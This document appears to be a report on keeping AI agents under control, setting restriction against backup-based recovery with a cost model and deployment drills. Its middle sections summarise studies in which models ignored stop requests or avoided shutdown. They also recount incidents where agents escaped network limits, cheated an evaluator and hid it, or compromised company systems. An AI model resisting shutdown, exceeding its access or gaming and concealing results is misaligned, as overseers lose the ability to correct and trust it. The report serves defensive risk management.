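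Soares and colleagues think a system more intelligent than people might get around limits that looked solid to its designers. They call it unwise to build a system "that wants to resist its creators but cannot", and would instead remove the incentive to resist. They compare relying on limits to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

Anthropic has observed a milder version of this problem. Its engineers write that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. The engineers still rely on firm limits in the agent's environment. For present systems, this is compatible with the position of Soares and colleagues. They give a good reason not to rely on restriction alone, but they had no working design for a corrigible agent, so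 a company deploying an agent this year needs some other protection. Restrictions that remove an ability entirely should also stay effective longer than those that depend on outwitting the agent.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, doubt that AI needs a special theory of control. They expect companies to adopt it gradually, as they did electricity and computers, so most failures will appear while the stakes are still limited. They recommend established methods such as fail-safes, circuit breakers, monitoring and least privilege, along with more resilient institutions so that society can absorb the failures that still occur. They favour many of the same restrictions as Bostrom but disagree with him about whether ordinary limits will keep working as systems improve. The recent behaviour of AI agents gives some evidence on that question.

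### What current models do when told to stop

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study. It inserted stop requests into recorded coding sessions and tracked how seven models responded across 63,000 tests. The models could check whether a request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the set of tasks.

The table shows results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks where resistance was most common. The last column comes from separate runs without a way to check, in which the researchers hid a fake stop request in a file or query result.

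| Model | Did not comply, could check the request | Did not comply, could not check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

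Much of the apparent resistance is therefore caution about who sent the request. With no way to check the sender, Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of genuine requests but obeyed only one fake, while Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed almost all the genuine requests and most of the fakes. Stop commands need authentication as much as payments do, because an attacker who can stop an agent halfway through a migration can do real damage.

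Models sometimes didn't comply even after confirming that a request was genuine. This accounted for 60.8% of the non-compliant responses in the tests based on real developers' sessions. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses from those sessions, the model hardly resisted, agreeing to stop but choosing the option to postpone. In others, it put the task first or wanted to submit nearly finished work. In 77% of the non-compliant responses from runs without a way to check, the agent neither stopped nor formally refused, and usually carried on working, so a company that watches only for refusals would miss most of these responses.

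Older models resisted more often in a test by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), which Thorstad summarises. Thirteen models worked through mathematics problems and learned partway that continuing would lead to their shutdown. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the instructions told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instructions put shutdown above everything else. In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting when they were told exactly how to shut themselves down.

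Models have also got past technical limits. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes incidents between May and July 2026 in which agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. This rate is very low, but a single such incident can be serious.

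Developers have written rules against this kind of behaviour. Anthropic's published rules already forbid its models from ever resisting shutdown, and in September 2026 Microsoft proposed a similar rule for its models, along with bans on adopting new goals or expanding their scope without permission. These rules describe developers' aims, and only tests and incidents show how far the models follow them.

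The incidents also led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the danger. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". The company attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures. In its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, Anthropic still considered it very unlikely that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour had gone unnoticed. Anthropic is assessing its own products, but raising the risk estimate goes against its commercial interest.

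### Overeager work and a goal of avoiding control

An agent that ignores a stop request to finish processing invoices differs from one that tries to escape supervision whatever its task. Both may run the same command, so a single incident often can't show which kind of agent the company has. Their behaviour should differ when the task changes. Cancelling the work, for example, removes an overeager agent's reason to continue, but an agent that aims to avoid control would still have a reason to resist.

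The results from Biyani and colleagues mostly fit overeagerness. The study tested six kinds of stop request, and on all three sets of tasks agents resisted least when told that the team had cancelled the task. When Kimi K3 was warned that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, it responded that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. The large effect of clearer instructions in the earlier mathematics test also suggests overeagerness. The OpenAI incidents are harder to classify. The agents may have hidden their cheating to get a better score, but hiding it also kept the evaluator from correcting them. An agent that conceals its work is dangerous whether it wants a better score or wants to avoid correction.

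These tests can't rule out that a model has a goal of avoiding control. Biyani and colleagues gave every model an ordinary task and didn't test for goals the models might have acquired in training. They also measured only what happened after a stop request arrived, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would have got a perfect score.

A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that, by Anthropic's own scoring, awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice by the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts. The post criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Low rates of resistance in tests are therefore weaker evidence about real use than they appear.

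The two problems need different remedies. Clear instructions, authenticated stop requests and a safe way to save unfinished work should reduce overeager behaviour, because they leave the agent little to gain by continuing. These measures would do little about an agent that aimed to avoid control, since it could follow instructions while someone was watching and wait for a better opportunity. Against such an agent, the billing company would have to rely on what the agent can't reach, including the stop control, the logs and the backups.

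## Weighing restriction against recovery for a given task

Limits, backups and reviews all cost money, and few tasks need all three at full strength. A simple loss model can help a company decide which to pay for by comparing two options: restricting the agent, or having people approve some of its actions and repair the damage they fail to prevent.

### A simple loss model

The expected costs of the two approaches are:

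```
Restriction:             N × [ p(1 − b)D + fk ]
Approval with recovery:  N × [ p(1 − c)sD + at ]
```

In each formula, the first term is the damage that gets through, and the second is the cost of interrupting harmless work.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of actions the agent attempts | 10,000 |
| p | Share of those actions that are harmful | 0.0001 |
| D | Average damage from a harmful action that nobody stops or repairs | $50,000 |
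| b | Share of harmful actions that the restriction blocks | 0.9 |
| f | False-denial rate, the share of harmless actions it blocks | 0.004 |
| k | Cost of one false denial | $5 |
| c | Share of harmful actions that people catch | 0.136 |
| s | Share of the damage left after recovery | Varies |
| a | Share of actions that trigger an approval prompt | 0.2 |
| t | Cost of answering one prompt | $0.50 |

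The values for b and f are close to those of Claude Code's classifier, and c is the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers blocked dangerous commands. The other values are illustrative. The formula applies f to all actions instead of only the harmless ones, but this makes no practical difference when p is this small.

The company should expect one harmful attempt in 10,000 actions. Under restriction, that attempt has a one in ten chance of getting through, for an expected loss of $5,000, and 40 false denials add $200, for a total of $5,200. Approval with recovery costs $43,200 × s for damage, plus $1,000 for 2,000 prompts.

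| Approach | Nothing restored (s = 1) | s = 0.2 | s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction alone | $5,200 | $5,200 | $5,200 |
| Approval with recovery | $44,200 | $9,640 | $3,160 |
| Recovery without prompts | $50,000 | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Restriction plus recovery, without prompts | $5,200 | $1,200 | $450 |

Restriction and approval with recovery cost the same when

s = [p(1 − b)D + fk − at] / [p(1 − c)D] = 4,200 / 43,200 ≈ 0.097

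Approval with recovery is therefore cheaper only if the company can repair more than about 90% of the damage.

At s = 0.05, removing the prompts saves money because they cost $1,000 and prevent only $340 of damage. They pay for themselves only when s is above about 0.15. These results depend heavily on who answers the prompts. If reviewers caught 90% of harmful actions, the break-even point between restriction and approval with recovery would rise from 0.097 to 0.84.

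Restriction also costs more when it blocks more harmless work. With the 7.7% miss rate and 11.1% false-denial rate of Jing's complete system, restriction would cost $9,400, including $5,550 from false denials, and the break-even point would be about 0.19. Jing chose his cases to test the controls, so ordinary work might produce fewer refusals.

Combining restriction with recovery is the cheapest option in the table whenever the company can restore anything. The model excludes the cost of storing backups and practising restores, but at s = 0.05 the company could spend up to $4,750 per 10,000 actions on these and still gain by adding recovery to restriction.

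### When safeguards fail together

The $450 figure holds only if an action that gets past the restriction leaves the backups intact. If one credential gives access to both the data and the backups, as it did at PocketOS, s becomes 1. Restriction plus recovery then costs $5,200 again, and approval plus recovery costs $44,200 instead of $3,160.

This doesn't have to happen often to change the decision. Suppose a share q of harmful actions also destroys the backups, and the company can repair 95% of the damage from the rest. The average share of damage left is

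s = q + 0.05(1 − q)

This passes the break-even point of 0.097 when q reaches about 5%, so a single shared credential that matters in one in 20 incidents is enough to make restriction the better choice again.

Restriction and recovery can fail together even when the backups survive. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a procurement agent with broad access to finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, and changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent appears to have taken these actions, so the company notices late. The excessive access lowers b, and the misleading logs raise s by delaying the repair.

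A company can find such links by listing the credential, computer, network and staff that each safeguard depends on and looking for anything that appears more than once. ASD's ACSC recommends overlapping layers of security and several independent monitoring systems.

It also suggests having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. Suppose two checking agents each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of harmful actions will get past both, but if they run on the same model and misjudge the same actions, 10% may still get through. According to an industry analysis cited by Jing, agents can also route requests through each other, which undermines the rule that nobody approves their own request.

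### When nobody knows the rate of harmful attempts

A company rarely knows p before deployment, and even a good record leaves it uncertain. By a standard statistical rule, if n independent actions include no harmful one, p could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 10,000 harmless actions, p could therefore be about 0.0003, three times the value in the example.

The rate also depends on whether someone is attacking the agent. Anthropic reports that on one prompt injection benchmark, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, but attackers achieved 5% to 6% of their goals after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses.

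 A harmless month therefore tells the company little about what a determined attacker could do.

The better approach often doesn't depend on p. With the other example values, restriction is cheaper at any p if s is above about 0.12, because it lets less damage through and interrupts less work. At s = 0.05, restriction is cheaper only if fewer than about one action in 36,000 is harmful. A company that doesn't know p should start by measuring s, which it can do in a drill.

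### Losses a company can't survive

The model uses average damage, which can obscure a rare but very large loss. Suppose 99 of every 100 harmful actions cost nothing and the other costs $5 million. The average is $50,000, but a small company might not survive the $5 million loss.

If the agent takes 10,000 actions a month, the chance of that loss without safeguards is about 1% a month, or 45% over five years. Restriction with b = 0.9 lowers the five-year chance to about 6%, which may still be too high. If the loss comes from leaked data, recovery won't lower that chance much further.

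The company should therefore set a maximum acceptable loss before it compares averages, and withhold any access that could cause a larger loss. ASD's ACSC is stricter, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. Many companies already ignore this advice and let agents work on production systems, but it is still a reasonable starting point for a company that hasn't yet tested its safeguards.

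### Work the agent never attempts

A count of false denials includes only actions the agent tried. If the company removes a tool, nobody sees a refusal, and users may stop asking for work that needs the tool. Suppose 50 tasks go undone as a result, and each would have saved $100. Restriction then costs $10,200 instead of $5,200, and the break-even point rises from 0.097 to about 0.21.

Anthropic argues that more is lost by not deploying agents as they become able to do the work of a person or a team. But the loss is only the difference between using the agent and using the next best option. If an ordinary script could do the task for $20 more than the agent, blocking the agent costs $20, however valuable the task is. The comparison should also include the risk of harm from the extra tasks an unrestricted agent would do.

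### A coding agent in a repository

Inside a repository, most of the protection comes from recovery. Suppose a coding agent makes 10 bad edits in 10,000 actions, each causing $2,000 of damage, and version control reverses all but 5% of the damage. The expected loss is $1,000. Approval prompts at the example's rates would cost another $1,000 and prevent only $136 of damage.

Recovery from the repository's history works only if the agent can't erase that history, so the shared copy of the repository should reject commands that rewrite it. The agent should still run in a sandbox with tight file and network limits to protect the developer's passwords and keys.

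Unnoticed bugs are the main weakness, because s grows the longer they stay in the code. The developer should therefore use the time she saves on prompts to review and test changes before they reach customers.

### An agent that administers a production database

An organization should rely mainly on restriction to protect a production database from an agent. Even with a good backup, a harmful write may leave customers unable to place orders for hours, and staff have to re-enter recent records. If the write would cause $500,000 in damage and recovery leaves 30% of it, the organization still loses $150,000.

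| Safeguards | Expected damage |
|---|---|
| None | $500,000 |
| Recovery alone | $150,000 |
| Restriction alone (b = 0.9) | $50,000 |
| Both | $15,000 |

Human review is also worthwhile here if writes are rare. If the agent proposes 20 writes, reviewing each carefully at $25 costs $500. A reviewer who caught only half of the harmful writes that passed the restriction would prevent $7,500 of damage on average.

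*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that run networks and computer systems. It finds comparatively strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change systems. This is a good reason to begin with read-only access. Anthropic likewise says that a company can deploy an agent that only reads a database far more widely than one that writes to production.

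An agent can be useful without permission to apply its own changes. In an example from Bilal and colleagues, a service slows down after an update. The agent looks up recent changes, runs a few queries to narrow down the cause, and proposes switching off the new feature. Separate software checks the proposal against the company's rules, then tries it on a small part of the system. If the trial makes things worse, the software reverses the change. The trial lowers D because a bad change reaches only a small share of customers before a person or software stops it.

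### An agent that sends email for a person

Restriction also matters more than recovery for email, because little can be undone once somebody has read a message. The safest arrangement for general correspondence is to let the agent write drafts but not send them.

Suppose the agent drafts 500 emails, five of which would cause $200 of harm each, or $1,000 in total. If reading a draft costs the user $0.50, reviewing all of them costs $250, which is worthwhile only if she catches more than a quarter of the harmful ones. Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share than that when reviewing commands, but participants in Yan's experiment caught a larger share when reviewing plain-language descriptions. A user should find an email to someone she knows easier to judge than a database command, although she may read less carefully by the hundredth draft.

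Some messages aren't worth reviewing. If a wrong meeting confirmation costs $5 to sort out, five errors cost $25, much less than paying someone to read 500 drafts. The company could let the agent send confirmations without review, but only to colleagues and from a fixed template. It could also block all attachments to new outside addresses, because one leaked contract might cost more than years of reviewing.

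### Tests before granting access

A company can measure most of these values before it gives an agent real access. Several government bodies published advice on such tests in 2026, including joint guidance from ASD's ACSC on 1 May (CISA, 2026). That guidance sets no pass marks, but a company can derive some from the loss model.

The other main document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with CISA and the National Security Agency. US agencies now call AI "super intelligence" because of an executive order of 29 September 2026. The ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

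| Test | What it estimates | Illustrative pass mark for the billing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Restore drill | s | Staged damage of $50,000 leaves less than $2,500 after recovery |
| Stop drill | D | The agent takes no action after the first 30 seconds, and the billing program still reads every invoice correctly |
| Forbidden actions | b | None of 300 varied attempts succeeds |
| Log of false denials | f and k | Fewer than four wrong refusals per 1,000 harmless actions |

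NIST recommends drills and simulations that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. To run a restore drill, the billing company could damage invoices in a copy of its system without telling the finance team, then add up the staff time, lost records and wrong payments that remain after the repair. It should repeat the drill with week-old damage, because s is likely to be larger. It should also test whether any credential the agent can reach is able to delete a decoy backup. If one can, the company can't rely on the s it measured.

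Stop drills test whether the company can limit the damage during an incident. An agent that sends 30 emails a minute will send 150 if stopping it takes five minutes. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urges organisations to stay able to shut agents down immediately. Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* reports that the NCSC also considers an agent not ready to deploy if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain what it does.

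Someone also has to decide to use the stop control. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the US guidance calls for policies on when to take a model or test offline. A drill should therefore include an ambiguous alert, such as an unusual but possibly legitimate batch of refunds, to test whether staff know who is allowed to stop the agent.

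### Trying forbidden actions and checking the logs

ASD's ACSC recommends regularly assessing whether an agent can bypass its safeguards, including monitors, input filters and human approval. NIST tells organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. It advises having both people and AI systems test controls before deployment, but using AI attackers only where a stray action couldn't harm a critical system.

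If the controls block all 30 attempts in a test, they might still miss about 10% of similar attempts. If they block all 300 in a larger test, they might still miss about 1%. The attempts have to differ, since 300 versions of the same deletion command test only one weakness.

Jing's test set is a useful model. Besides attacks and harmless tasks, it includes 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file or a log the software can't write to, to test whether the system refuses to act when its own controls are broken. He finalized the cases before testing any version of his system. The tests found four defects that design reviews had missed. One of them had made the system stricter, so it didn't show up in the overall scores.

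If a model makes the decision, the company should run each case several times. Jing repeatedly gave three models the same cases at a setting meant to minimise randomness, and their answers agreed across runs for only 49% to 71% of cases.

A log of refusals doesn't show which ones were wrong, so somebody has to review a sample. ASD's ACSC prioritizes reviewing cases where a safeguard triggered or a person refused an action. For each false denial, the company should also record how long the work was delayed, to get a value for k. It also has to ask users which tasks they have stopped giving the agent, since the log doesn't show tasks that nobody attempts.

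The log needs testing too. Jing's system lost 9.7% of records when two programs wrote to the log at once, and 31.3% when eight did. A company can check for such losses by generating a known number of refusals during a busy period and counting how many reach the log.

A company estimating p also has to decide which incidents to count. NIST's definition of a control incident excludes actions that result from prompt injection, because an attacker's instructions still count as instructions. This exclusion helps separate an agent's own misbehaviour from attacks, but the company should count both.

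Official guidance is incomplete. In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed its security controls for single agents and groups of agents as proposed use cases. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed an update to NIST's general incident-response guidelines as future work.

### Widening and narrowing access

ASD's ACSC recommends deploying agents in phases, with more access and autonomy at each phase, and reducing both after failures. Bilal and colleagues propose a written contract for each level of autonomy. It names the permitted tools, the evidence and checks required, a limit on how much the agent may do, and the duties for introducing and reversing changes. For the billing agent, such a plan could look like this:

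| Stage | Access | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read invoices and draft corrections | All 300 forbidden attempts blocked; restore drill passed |
| 2 | Apply corrections to a copy of the database | 3,000 corrections without a harmful one; stop drill passed |
| 3 | Change up to 100 live invoices an hour, after saving their old values | Low rates of false denials and errors over several months; larger restore drill passed |
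| 4 | Change up to 1,000 live invoices an hour, with a person approving each batch | No further stage planned |

The figure of 3,000 depends on how much damage the company will accept. Suppose a harmful correction at stage 3 leaves $50 of damage after recovery, and the company accepts an expected loss of $0.05 per correction. p must then be below 0.001, which takes about 3,000 harmless corrections to show. If a mistake could leave $2,500 of damage, the company would need about 150,000 harmless corrections. Good behaviour alone can therefore justify small increases in access, but for larger ones the company has to rely on tested limits and recovery.

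A company should narrow an agent's access faster than it widens it. ASD's ACSC recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions after unexpected behaviour and barring agents from changing their own privileges. The trigger can be a near miss, which NIST defines as an event that caused no control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the billing agent tries to use a credential it found in an unrelated file, the company should move it back to stage 1 even if the credential didn't work.

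NIST also advises verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. According to Johnson, executives should be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project under the guidance, and should hear about the risks first. At the billing company, a manager who isn't waiting for the agent's work could make those decisions. The company should also repeat the tests when it changes the model or adds a tool, because the agent's old record may no longer apply.

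The same evidence can justify removing a limit. If a rule causes 120 false denials a month at $5 each and prevents about $50 of expected damage, the company loses about $550 a month by keeping it. It should replace the rule with a narrower one, unless the rule also prevents a loss the company couldn't survive.
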